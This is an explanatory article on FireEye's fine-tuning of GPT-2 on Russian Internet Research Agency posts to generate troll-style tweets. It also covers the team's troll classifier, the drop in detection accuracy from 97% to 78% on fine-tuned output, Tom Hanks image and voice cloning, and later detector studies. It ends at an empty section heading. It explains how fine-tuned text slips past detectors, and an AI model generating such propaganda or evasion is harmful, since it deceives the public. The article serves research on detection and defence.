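# FireEye's Fine-Tuned GPT-2 Propaganda Demonstration, 2019–2020

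## OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and the people who tested it

In 2019 the American security company FireEye took GPT-2, a text-writing program from the AI company OpenAI, and trained it further on social media posts by the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The IRA was a Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary Americans around the 2016 US election. GPT-2 then wrote new posts in the same style. Rahman, Tully and Foster described the work in *Attention is All They Need* in November 2019. Tully and Foster added faked images and voices in *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations*, a talk at the Black Hat USA security conference on 5 August 2020.

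Both publications concern influence operations, which are coordinated and deceptive efforts to shape public opinion, often through fake accounts. FireEye calls them "information operations". Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use them to fake social media content. FireEye tested that concern by fine-tuning GPT-2 on posts from a real operation.

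### Language models and fine-tuning

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the opening "The polls close at", a good language model assigns a high probability to "eight" and almost none to "giraffe". In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) express the probability of a whole text *x*, made up of the symbols *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, as a product of such predictions:

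*p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is the probability of one symbol given all the symbols before it. The symbols are words or fragments of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. During training, a computer goes through a large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the symbols that actually came next more probable. To write text, the computer draws a symbol at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

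Radford and colleagues collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of other users' approval. After cleaning, they had slightly more than eight million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. Because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, its writing resembled them more than it resembled tweets, and Rahman and colleagues noted its relatively formal grammar and punctuation.

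Fine-tuning gets around this problem by further training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The task can still be predicting the next word, but training starts from the model's existing parameters. The model keeps most of what it has learned about English, while its predictions about length, vocabulary, punctuation and subject shift towards the new material. Tully and Foster compared this to a professional tennis player taking up badminton, who doesn't need to relearn how to swing a racket. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-2, using Amazon reviews, so that a user could generate a fake review by choosing a star rating and product category.

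Fine-tuning a published model costs far less than training one from scratch and takes less data. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for seven days at $8 per chip per hour (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Tully and Foster put the cost of fine-tuning at tens of dollars, enough to rent a graphics processor in the cloud for a day. They thought the work was not quite trivial but well short of "brain surgery", since researchers often publish tutorials with their code.

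Fine-tuning depends on someone else having paid to train the original model and then released it. OpenAI's decision to publish or withhold GPT-2 therefore made a real difference in 2019 to a propagandist with a modest budget. It would make very little difference now, since Karpathy put the cost of matching GPT-2 from scratch at about $73 in January 2026.

### The warning and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. It warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate "abusive or faked content to post on social media", and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up private information). OpenAI published only the smallest model and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training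 code.

FireEye's experiment concerns the faked social media content. Political actors already ran fake accounts and employed teams of people to harass others online, and OpenAI worried that a machine that wrote for them would make this work cheaper. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-2 could do this unattended. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and even on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, about half of the samples were reasonable, so a person still had to discard the bad ones.

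OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers would be able to reproduce the model. It then released the remaining versions one at a time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, that the gaps allowed time to study each model's risks before the next release. OpenAI released the last and largest version on 5 November, as The Next Web reported that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

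| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Number OpenAI first gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The two columns differ because OpenAI miscounted at first and later corrected the figures. FireEye used the model labeled "345M" in early documents and "355M" in later ones.

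In May 2019 OpenAI judged the 355M model's risk of misuse to be higher than the smallest model's but "substantially lower" than the 1.5B model's. It said that coherent text was harder to get from the 355M model than from the largest one. It added that many actors could already train a model of similar ability, which is more a reason to think that withholding the 355M model would achieve little than to think it safe. Measurements by Radford and colleagues are consistent with OpenAI's claim about coherence. On a test of predicting the last word of a sentence from at least 50 tokens of context, the 355M model was right 55% of the time and the 1.5B model 63%.

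A model's ability to stay coherent over a long text is a poor guide to how well it writes tweets. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as a model whose samples could stay coherent for a page or more, and a smaller model's weakness shows most at that length. A troll's post is only a sentence or two long, so the 355M model's main weakness would matter less in a fake tweet than in a fake news article. OpenAI made a single judgement in May for all kinds of misuse.

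OpenAI was also limited in what it could learn about who might misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues ranked potential abusers by skill and resources, from low-skilled people acting from ideology or curiosity, through programmers able to build something like a spam tool, to "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for well-resourced, often state-sponsored groups with a long-term agenda. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of the less skilled groups, and wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which accompanied the last release, that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". But state-backed groups do not plan their work on public forums. FireEye specialised in tracking such groups, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that companies of this kind, along with governments, were better equipped to fight them than OpenAI, which could not devote significant resources to the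 task.

### The Internet Research Agency and its posts

By that description, the IRA is among the most capable actors. *Engaging with others*, a peer-reviewed study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, places it at the centre of a Russian effort to sow discord among American voters during and after the 2016 election. Its English-language Twitter accounts had fixed personas. Some posed as local news outlets, under names such as "KansasDailyNews", and shared articles from real ones, according to Good Authority's *What's the strategy of Russia's Internet trolls*. Others, such as "SouthLoneStar", posed as white conservatives. Clemson University professors Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren gave the main types the labels that later researchers have used, including "Right Troll" and "Left Troll".

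According to *Engaging with others*, the trolls changed their tactics over time. A new group began by replying to prominent users in the circles it wanted to join, then spent months building up followers with a roughly equal mix of its own posts and retweets of outsiders. In September and October 2016, the left-wing and right-wing trolls switched again, and more than 90% of their output became retweets of people outside the network. Those retweets boosted over 100,000 accounts, most of them fairly small and already sympathetic to the troll's persona.

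So writing was only part of the IRA's work. A text generator could have written the original posts and perhaps the replies, which mattered most while the accounts were establishing themselves. It would have added little to the mass retweeting around the election, because retweeting requires no new text.

The posts survive as public data because several groups worked to save them. New (2018) pointed out in *Cataloging Russian Troll Tweets* that when Twitter deletes an account, it also removes the account's tweets from view, so the company's purge of the trolls removed much of the evidence. Congress had published a partial list of the account names. The Washington Times (2018) reported that three people familiar with Twitter's data systems used this list to recover more than 200,000 deleted tweets, which NBC News put online in February 2018 for other newsrooms and the public.

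That summer, the news site FiveThirtyEight posted a much larger collection on the code-sharing site GitHub so that others could explore it (FlowingData, 2018). Linvill and Warren had gathered nearly three million tweets, which came from 2,848 accounts and ran from February 2012 to May 2018, according to *Compiling Russian Troll Tweets* (New, 2018). Twitter released its own archive in October 2018. These groups wanted people to be able to study the operation, but they also unintentionally supplied a large, free and already labelled sample of one propagandist's style, which is what fine-tuning requires.

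### FireEye and the three authors

FireEye had a team of analysts who tracked influence operations. They had exposed several that served Iranian political interests. One ran a network of fake news sites and social media accounts. In another, which FireEye named "Distinguished Impersonator", the operators posed as journalists and asked real experts and political figures for interviews that they could turn to Iran's advantage. Finding such activity took expert human judgement, and Rahman and colleagues said they looked to automation because of the volume of social media traffic. They said they aimed to help FireEye's analysts detect propaganda, and the generator was one part of that project.

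Lee Foster led the analysts. According to the speaker notes for his talk with Tully, he was senior manager of information operations analysis and had trained in political science, intelligence and international security. Sajidur Rahman came from the University of Florida, and the research took place during a three-month summer internship at FireEye. A very small team could thus complete the whole demonstration in one summer, though it had expert colleagues and good hardware.

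Philip Tully, the data scientist, had written his doctoral research on simulated neural circuits before he moved into security. In 2016, when he worked at ZeroFOX, a social media security company in Baltimore, he and John Seymour presented their attack tool SNAP_R at the Black Hat conference. It wrote phishing tweets for individual targets. Their paper *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* explains that the program picked out promising users from their profiles and found a subject that each of them often tweeted about. A neural network of an older type than GPT-2 then wrote a tweet on that subject with a link. The program posted the tweet during the hour of the day when the target was usually most active.

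Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, reported a success rate of between 30% and 66% in a trial on 90 users, compared with 5–14% in earlier reports on mass phishing and 45% for large-scale phishing tailored by hand. The range is wide because automated programs also follow links. Seymour and Tully counted 30% as clearly human clicks because they came through Twitter itself, and another 36% as probably human because they came from countries where such programs were unlikely to operate. The links led only to Google's home page.

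Seymour and Tully also ran SNAP_R for two hours against a person doing the same job with ready-made messages. The program reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. They concluded that their tool had outperformed the human, which was true of total clicks, but the person did slightly better per message, at 38% against 34%. The program got more clicks because it sent more than six times as many messages, and OpenAI also feared that GPT-2 would allow high volume at low cost. Unlike Seymour and Tully, the FireEye team did not measure how social media users responded, because it kept its GPT-2 experiment offline.

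## How FireEye made GPT-2 write like a troll farm

### The training posts

Rahman and colleagues needed a large sample of the IRA's writing to build the generator, so they combined four public collections, three from Twitter and one from Reddit.

| Collection | Size as FireEye gave it | What FireEye used |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | over 200,000 tweets | tweets from 2014 to 2017 |
| FiveThirtyEight | over 1.8 million tweets | tweets from 2012 to 2018, from accounts labelled Left Troll, Right Troll or Fearmonger |
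| Twitter Elections Integrity | almost 3 million tweets | tweets from the IRA's effort around the 2016 election |
| Reddit Suspicious Accounts | 944 accounts | comments and submissions of suspected IRA origin |

Two of these figures are smaller than the full collections. FiveThirtyEight published nearly three million tweets, so the 1.8 million probably covers only the three account types the team kept. Twitter's October 2018 release contained nearly 10 million tweets from 3,836 accounts, according to downes.ca's *Twitterbots*. The IRA also wrote in other languages besides English, which may explain why FireEye's figure is so much lower.

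The team then sampled English-language posts from the combined data, but did not give the size of the sample. Adding up the figures in the table would overstate it, because many tweets probably appear in more than one of the three Twitter collections, which all cover the same organisation's accounts.

Rahman and colleagues also described no step that removed retweets, which dominated the trolls' output shortly before the 2016 election. If the retweets stayed in, GPT-2 learned part of its troll style from real Americans whom the trolls retweeted, which makes the experiment a less exact test of whether GPT-2 can imitate the IRA's own writers. This would hardly matter to a propagandist, who wants to sound like those Americans.

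### Training on the posts

The team used the 355M model, loaded from a free software library maintained by the company Hugging Face. For much of that summer's internship it was the largest model available, because OpenAI didn't release the next size up until August 2019.

Before training, the team added a marker meaning "end of text" to every post. One post warned that a Ukrainian nuclear plant "can explode at any time and that's awful! OMG!" and ended with the hashtag #Nukraine, followed by the marker. From thousands of such examples, the model learned that these posts end after a sentence or two, often on a hashtag. When the model writes, the program keeps adding words until the model produces the marker. GPT-2 had learned from whole web pages, so its output would otherwise tend to run much longer than a tweet.

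Training used the same task as OpenAI's original training, predicting the next word. People did not have to label anything for this, because each post supplies its own correct answers. The computer ran posts through the model and, at every position, looked up the probability that the model had given to the symbol that actually came next. The standard measure of error for a text of *n* symbols is the average

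*L* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*s*₁) + ln *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) + … + ln *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)]

If the model gave the right symbol a probability of 99%, that symbol adds only 0.01 to the sum, but at 1% it adds about 4.6. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters to lower *L*. Rahman and colleagues spread this work over up to eight graphics processors (GPUs) without needing to redesign the model.

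### What the model wrote

The team compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning by giving both versions the same opening, "It's disgraceful that". The original model continued in its usual web-page prose. The fine-tuned model wrote posts that the team described as "short yet biting". The posts expressed certainty and outrage about political issues and used emphasis such as exclamation marks. They ended with hashtags and emojis, as real users' posts often do. In one sample, the words "disgrace", "ban", "Immigrants" and "America" came before a hashtag.

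Because the opening was the same, fine-tuning must account for the change in length, punctuation and layout. The outrage is harder to attribute to fine-tuning, because anyone finishing a sentence that starts with "It's disgraceful that" will complain about something. A neutral opening would have better tested whether the model had picked up the trolls' anger as well as their formatting.

The team showed only a few samples and did not explain how it chose them. It also did not report checking whether the model had copied phrases or whole posts from its training data. Tully and Foster argued that the main attraction of synthetic text for propagandists was variety, since operators often post identical text from many accounts and a generator would reduce the need to do so. A model that mostly recycled old IRA tweets would offer much less variety.

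Training one model on both Left Trolls and Right Trolls, which posed as people with opposite politics, created another practical problem. A user can steer such a model only through the opening words, and has to discard any post that doesn't fit the account's persona. OpenAI's fake-review generator gave its user more control. FireEye could probably have got similar control by training a separate model for each type of troll, since FiveThirtyEight's data already labeled the accounts by type.

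### Perplexity and the cross-test

Besides these samples, the team produced one numerical measure of how well its models had learned the IRA's style. Perplexity shows how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It comes directly from the training error:

perplexity = *e*^*L* = *p*(*x*)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the correct words in a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the probability of the whole text is their product, 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. If fine-tuning raised all four probabilities to 1/2, the product would be 1/16 and the perplexity would fall to 2. A model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would score 1, while one that gave equal probability to every entry in GPT-2's vocabulary would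 score 50,257.

Rahman and colleagues used perplexity to compare the collections so they could choose one for training their troll-post classifier, a separate model that sorts IRA posts from benign ones. They left out Reddit, which had too few posts, and fine-tuned one language model on each of the three Twitter collections, holding back 33% of each collection as test data. They then scored all three models, along with the original GPT-2, on each set of held-back posts.

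Each fine-tuned model did best on posts from its own collection. The model trained on Twitter's Elections Integrity data had the lowest average perplexity across all the test sets, so the team chose that collection for the classifier.

The fine-tuned models predicted IRA posts held back from training better than the original GPT-2 did, which is good evidence that fine-tuning worked in the narrow sense. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned something peculiar to the IRA, because any model trained on tweets will pick up hashtags, links and short sentences, and so will predict other tweets better than a model trained on web pages. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed another model fine-tuned on ordinary Americans' political tweets. If that model had predicted the held-back IRA posts almost as well, most of the improvement would have come from learning features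 common to tweets in general.

The overlap between the collections also makes the averages harder to interpret. A tweet held back for testing from the NBC News data could also have been among the training posts from Twitter's archive, unless the team removed duplicates, which it didn't mention doing. Twitter's collection was the largest, so the model trained on it was the most likely to have had the other collections' test posts in its training data.

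Rahman and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had generated "credible synthetic text with low perplexity scores". But the cross-test measured how well the models predicted existing IRA posts. A model can do this well and still write posts that contradict themselves or make no sense, so credibility has to be tested separately.

### The attention picture

The team also tried to look inside the fine-tuned model. GPT-2 uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier word should count when it predicts the next one. For the current word, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*. For every word it can look back to, it computes another list, called a key, *k*. It multiplies the two lists element by element and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the query and key match well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that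 add up to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, word *j* gets the share

*a*ⱼ = *e*^(*q*·*k*ⱼ) / Σₘ *e*^(*q*·*k*ₘ)

With three words that score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Rahman and colleagues used a visualisation tool called bertviz to draw these links for one of the generated posts. When the model had written "America" and was about to add a hashtag, this part of it gave a lot of weight to "ban", "Immigrants" and "disgrace". The team suggested that analysts could use such links to find the keywords that belong together in a campaign, then search for other accounts that use the same combinations.

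The picture is a single qualitative example, and the team acknowledged that it "only scratches the surface" of the model. According to the AI publication TOPBOTS, even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention mechanisms each, which gives 144 patterns for any one sentence. The 355M model has more. Someone who looks through that many patterns will find some that seem meaningful. The team did not test whether these pictures helped analysts find more troll accounts than they would have found by counting which words appear together.

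### The Black Hat version and what it cost

Tully and Foster discussed the generator again in their Black Hat talk of August 2020. Their slides, *Repurposing Neural Networks* (2020), link to the November 2019 post for the samples from before and after fine-tuning, so the text part of the talk was mostly the earlier work with more attention to cost. Five days later, Rahman and Tully presented the project again in *Combating Social Media Information Operations with Neural Language Models* (2020) at *ScAINet '20* (2020), a USENIX summit on security and AI.

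Tully and Foster reported in 2020 that fine-tuning GPT-2 took only a few hours on a single GPU. It cost tens of dollars, compared with about $43,000 for training the model from scratch.

That ratio is probably somewhat too high. The $43,000 appears to be for the largest GPT-2, while FireEye fine-tuned a model with less than a quarter as many parameters. If cost rises in proportion to size, training the 355M model from scratch would have cost about $10,000, which is still hundreds of times more than fine-tuning it. Tully and Foster did not compare the cost of using the fine-tuned model with the cost of human writers, a comparison that would matter more to a propagandist. An operation like the IRA had no need to train a language model from scratch, because it already paid people to write. Whether the fine-tuned model would save it money would depend on the writers' wages and on how much of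 their work the model could take over.

The talk also covered the same method applied to pictures and sound, with the actor Tom Hanks as the target. For the pictures, Tully and Foster downloaded a few hundred photographs of Hanks, cropped them around the face, and used them to train StyleGAN2, a free image generator, further for less than a day on one GPU. The resulting model could produce any number of new portraits that closely resembled him. For the voice, they used SV2TTS, which turns typed text into speech in the voice of a recorded speaker. It needed only a few audio samples and ran on an ordinary laptop without a GPU. They wrote scripts like those they saw in influence operations, including one in which the cloned voice claimed that leaked documents proved a foreign minister corrupt. Tully and Foster said the speech was somewhat robotic but, in their "subjective view", similar to Hanks's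 voice, and they thought it would pass for a recording of cell-phone quality. As with the text, they did not ask anyone outside the project to judge the results.

### Could non-experts do it?

One of the talk's closing points was that "nonexperts" could do this kind of fine-tuning and use it in influence operations. Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020) similarly reported that free tools on GitHub were reducing the expertise needed to make a convincing fake. This is well supported, since the model, the software and the training posts were all free to download, the training task needed no labels, and other people had already written tutorials.

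The people who did the work were not beginners, however. Rahman was a graduate student with a three-month internship to spend on the project, Tully had already built SNAP_R, and both could draw on Foster's analysts. The three months also covered the classifier and the cross-test, so the generator alone must have taken less time. But FireEye did not test how far someone without training could get. The evidence fits a programmer with some machine learning experience better than a complete novice. Such a programmer belongs to the middle group in OpenAI's ranking of potential abusers. A state-backed organisation could easily hire one, so skill would not have been much of an obstacle for the IRA.

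The rest of a campaign is harder to automate. Someone still has to manage the accounts and keep each persona consistent. FireEye's generator produced single posts without taking into account what an account had already posted. Its output also could not reflect later news, because its training posts stopped in 2018.

Foreign operators struggle to capture the "nuances and context" of the society they are targeting. In their strongest claim, Rahman and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model could let operators skip this work. But a model that learns from the IRA's posts also learns the IRA's mistakes, and few Americans would write "Zaporozhia NPP" in a tweet about a nuclear plant. An operator who wanted to sound more American would do better to fine-tune on posts by real Americans, which FireEye did not try.

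Anticipating doubts about quality, Tully and Foster argued that people read social media quickly and are used to posts full of errors, so a fake needs only to be "good enough" for some vocal users not to question it. This is plausible, especially for text as short as a tweet. But the team did not survey readers or publish any of the posts, so it had no evidence of how people would react.

The team also did not report what share of the model's posts were usable, and the amount of labour saved depends heavily on that share. Suppose an operator needs five seconds to read a generated post and decide whether to keep it. If half of the posts are good, roughly the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-2 on familiar subjects, each usable post takes ten seconds of work. If only one in twenty is good, each takes 100 seconds, and a practised troll could probably write a tweet by hand faster.

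## What FireEye found about detection

FireEye ran two detection experiments. In 2019 the team trained a classifier to recognise posts that resemble the IRA's, whether a person or a machine wrote them. In 2020 it tested whether an existing detector could identify machine-written posts. Posts from FireEye's generator should set off both, but a tweet that an IRA employee typed should set off only the classifier. A voter with no link to any influence operation might set off the detector if she uses a chatbot to tidy up her English.

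### The troll-post classifier

Rahman and colleagues built the classifier by fine-tuning GPT-2 on labelled posts. They labelled posts from Twitter's collection of IRA tweets as 1 and benign English-language posts as 0. The benign posts came from verified accounts, which mostly belonged to prominent people and organisations. One was a tweet about a television interview with Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive.

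The team put a marker at the start and end of each post. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the numbers it computes at the final marker can reflect the whole post. A new output layer turned those numbers into a probability *q* that the post came from the IRA. For a post with label *y*, the standard measure of error is

*L*_class = −[*y* ln *q* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *q*)]

For an IRA post, a *q* of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a *q* of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3. A second output layer carried on predicting the next word, and the team trained the model on both errors together:

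*L*_total = *L*_class + *λ* × *L*

Here *L* is the next-word error the team also used to train the generator, and *λ* sets its weight. Rahman and colleagues found that adding next-word prediction sped up training and helped the classifier generalise. This is probably because a label gives the model only one right answer per post, while next-word prediction gives it one at every position.

The team tested the classifier on about 66,000 posts that it had held back from training. The classifier gives each post a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it. Lowering the threshold catches more IRA posts but also flags more benign ones. The ROC curve plots the share of IRA posts caught against the share of benign posts flagged at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain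 the AUC of a machine-text detector as the chance that a random AI-written passage scores higher than a random human one. Here, it is the chance that a random IRA post scores higher than a random benign one. If two IRA posts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign posts score 0.7 and 0.2, the IRA post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

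Rahman and colleagues described their AUC as high and concluded that the classifier "should generalize well to newly ingested social media posts". Their test was too narrow to support that conclusion, because the held-back posts came from the same two sources as the training posts. It showed only that the classifier could tell the IRA's tweets from those of verified accounts.

These two groups differ in many ways unrelated to propaganda. Celebrities, journalists and press offices write about many subjects, often in a polished style, while the trolls posed as ordinary partisans and wrote largely about politics. A classifier that had learned only to separate angry amateurs from professionals would have done well on FireEye's test. It would then have flagged many real Americans who were angry about politics, the people an analyst most needs it not to flag. The team also didn't say whether tweets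 from one account could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the classifier could have scored well by recognising an account's habits.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Troll*, set a harder test. They took troll accounts from three state-backed campaigns, including the IRA's, and compared them with other users, many of whom had posted on related topics. Their system also had an easier job in one respect, because it judged an account's whole timeline and not a single post. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls) with recall *R* (the share of trolls that the system flags):

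F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The system scored 0.885 with full training, 0.717 with only five labelled examples, and 0.648 with none. An F1 score can't be converted into an AUC, so we can't use these figures to estimate how well FireEye's classifier would have done. But they do suggest that a new campaign is much harder to spot than one the system has already been trained on. The system also wrongly flagged a genuine user who had written about geopolitics and "human civilization".

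FireEye intended its classifier to help analysts decide what to look at first, and an imperfect ranking can still be useful for that. The team did not report running the classifier on the generator's posts.

### Testing OpenAI's machine-text detector

Tully and Foster tested whether the generated posts could be recognised as machine-written, using a detector that OpenAI had released in November 2019 with the largest GPT-2. OpenAI had built the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. The training examples were texts by the largest GPT-2 and web pages from GPT-2's own training data. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the detector was right about 95% of the time on a test with 5,000 texts of each kind, each 510 tokens (roughly 350 words) long.

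Tully and Foster first ran the detector on ordinary GPT-2 text, where it was over 97% accurate. On posts from their fine-tuned model, accuracy fell to about 78%. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and classifies it as fake if the score is above 0.5. Ordinary GPT-2 text mostly scored close to 1, while the scores of the fine-tuned posts shifted towards 0.5.

The result is striking, but Tully and Foster did not say how many posts they tested or which human-written posts they compared with the generated ones. It is therefore unclear how often the detector mistook a real tweet for a fake.

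FireEye's researchers worried most that a propagandist's fine-tuning data would probably be private, so defenders could not use it to train a matching detector. They called this an asymmetry. FireEye's detector test imitated that situation fairly well, because OpenAI had trained the detector without any IRA-style text.

### Changed style or short length?

Fine-tuning had made the generated text much shorter and more informal, and OpenAI's detector had not learned to classify text in the style of social media. Tully and Foster acknowledged that they had not separated the effects of length, style, model size, and settings.

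Longer texts are easier to detect because evidence accumulates faster than random variation. Suppose each word gives a detector a small amount of evidence, *d* on average, with random variation of size *σ*. After *n* words, the total evidence averages *nd* and its random variation is *σ*√*n*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √*n* × *d*/*σ*. A 350-word text has about 16 times as many words as a 22-word tweet, which makes its ratio about four times as high. Real words are not independent of each other, so this is only a rough guide.

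Solaiman and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Their detector's accuracy passed 90% only at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. Tweets are usually much shorter, so accuracy would probably have been below 90% even on ordinary GPT-2 text if FireEye had cut it to tweet length. Length could therefore explain a good part of the drop.

Early evidence also suggested that style affects detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, detection accuracy dropped to 76%. The closeness to FireEye's 78% is partly a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure comes from earlier work with simpler detectors. Reviews tend to be longer than tweets, so length is less likely to be the whole explanation for the lower accuracy.

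FireEye could have partly settled the question by running the detector on ordinary GPT-2 text of tweet length. Later studies have come closer to isolating each cause. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1% of AI text written from a basic prompt, but 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author. The passages were the same length in both cases, so the change in style must have caused the difference.

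*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of social media messages affects detection. Its best detector had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. Detectors not trained on such messages did much worse, with most scoring around 0.6 on the shortest and just under 0.8 on the longest. Both causes therefore affect detection, but nobody can say how much each contributed to FireEye's fall of 19 percentage points.

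### What the accuracy figures mean at scale

An accuracy of 97% sounds good enough to use. On a social network, however, most posts are human-written, and even a low error rate on those produces a large number of false alarms. Suppose a platform checks one million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. If *r* is the share of posts that are machine-written and *a* is the accuracy, the share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is

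*ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)]

| Accuracy | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 7,800 | 217,800 | 3.5% |
| 97% | 9,700 | 29,700 | 24.6% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91.0% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99.0% |

At 97% accuracy, three out of four flagged posts are written by real people. At 78%, only about one in 29 flagged posts is written by a machine. OpenAI had already said in August 2019 that a deployed detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. When it released its own detector that November, it said that 95% was not high enough to rely on alone.

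The example is harsh in assuming that the detector makes errors equally often on both kinds of post. A user can raise the threshold so that the detector flags very few human posts, though it will then miss more machine-written ones. If it caught 10% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged one human post in 10,000, it would flag 1,000 fakes and 99 real posts. It would miss most of the fakes but still be a good way to discover that an operation exists. Solaiman and colleagues made a similar point about extremist text that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had generated. They argued that if a detector almost never flags human writing, even one or two flagged texts in a hundred give reason to suspect a network.

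OpenAI also expected detection to rely heavily on metadata, the information that surrounds a text. Solaiman and colleagues gave the examples of how long someone takes to write a post, how many accounts share an internet address, and how users are connected. Platforms were already using such signals against human-run campaigns. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on how well a machine writes, so they could help even if its text were indistinguishable from a human's. But only the platform can see much of this information, so an outside company such as FireEye has to rely more on the posts themselves.

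### Machine-text detection in 2025 and 2026

For long texts, detectors have come close to the standard that OpenAI set. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on documents that averaged 751 words. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker, but other researchers have found similarly few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an earlier version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages used as human-written controls. If a detector that caught 97% of machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 2 in 20,100 human ones checked the million posts above, about 99% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

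Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose models such as Gemini 4 Carbon could match Pangram with no special training. However, they tested essays, news articles, fiction, peer reviews and similar texts, and social media posts are harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on passages of under 50 words and found that its accuracy largely held up, but the AI text in their study came from ordinary models following a prompt, not from models fine-tuned to write like a particular group.

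Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko ran the closest modern counterpart to FireEye's test in *When Detection Fails* (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write tweets on controversial subjects such as abortion and Brexit, before and after fine-tuning it on 2,000 real tweets. They then mixed the results with equal numbers of human tweets, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Who or what judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
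|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 38.0% | 51.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The ordinary model's tweets were recognizable because they contained far more emojis than people's tweets and were longer. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of both differences. Length may therefore still explain some of the drop in detection accuracy, even though every text was a tweet.

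These results support Tully and Foster's worry about private data. The detector that scored 71.6% was trained on labelled examples from the same model it was tested on, and a defender would rarely have such examples. When Dawkins and colleagues trained detectors on tweets from ordinary models, their accuracy on tweets from fine-tuned models was only 50% to 56%. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports the same weakness more generally. Detectors that did very well on the type of text they were trained on became much less accurate when the subject area or the generating model changed.

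OpenAI's 2019 detector did worse than guessing on ordinary GPT-4o tweets, so FireEye's 78% can't be used to estimate how well the detector would perform against current models. Jabarian and Imas likewise found that a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human writing, depending on the genre. Dawkins and colleagues did not test Pangram, so their results don't show how well the strongest current detectors would identify tweets from fine-tuned models.

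Judging whole accounts works better than judging single posts because it gives the detector more text. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this on a collection of real Twitter bots. The best AUC was only 0.72 on individual posts but rose to 0.99 when they averaged the scores of each account's posts. Twenty posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Investigators would often have that many, since an influence operation has to post repeatedly from the same accounts to build a following. However, the bots in this collection were relatively easy to catch. Researchers had found them through posts in which the bots revealed that they were AI.

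## How the test compares with other experiments and with real operations

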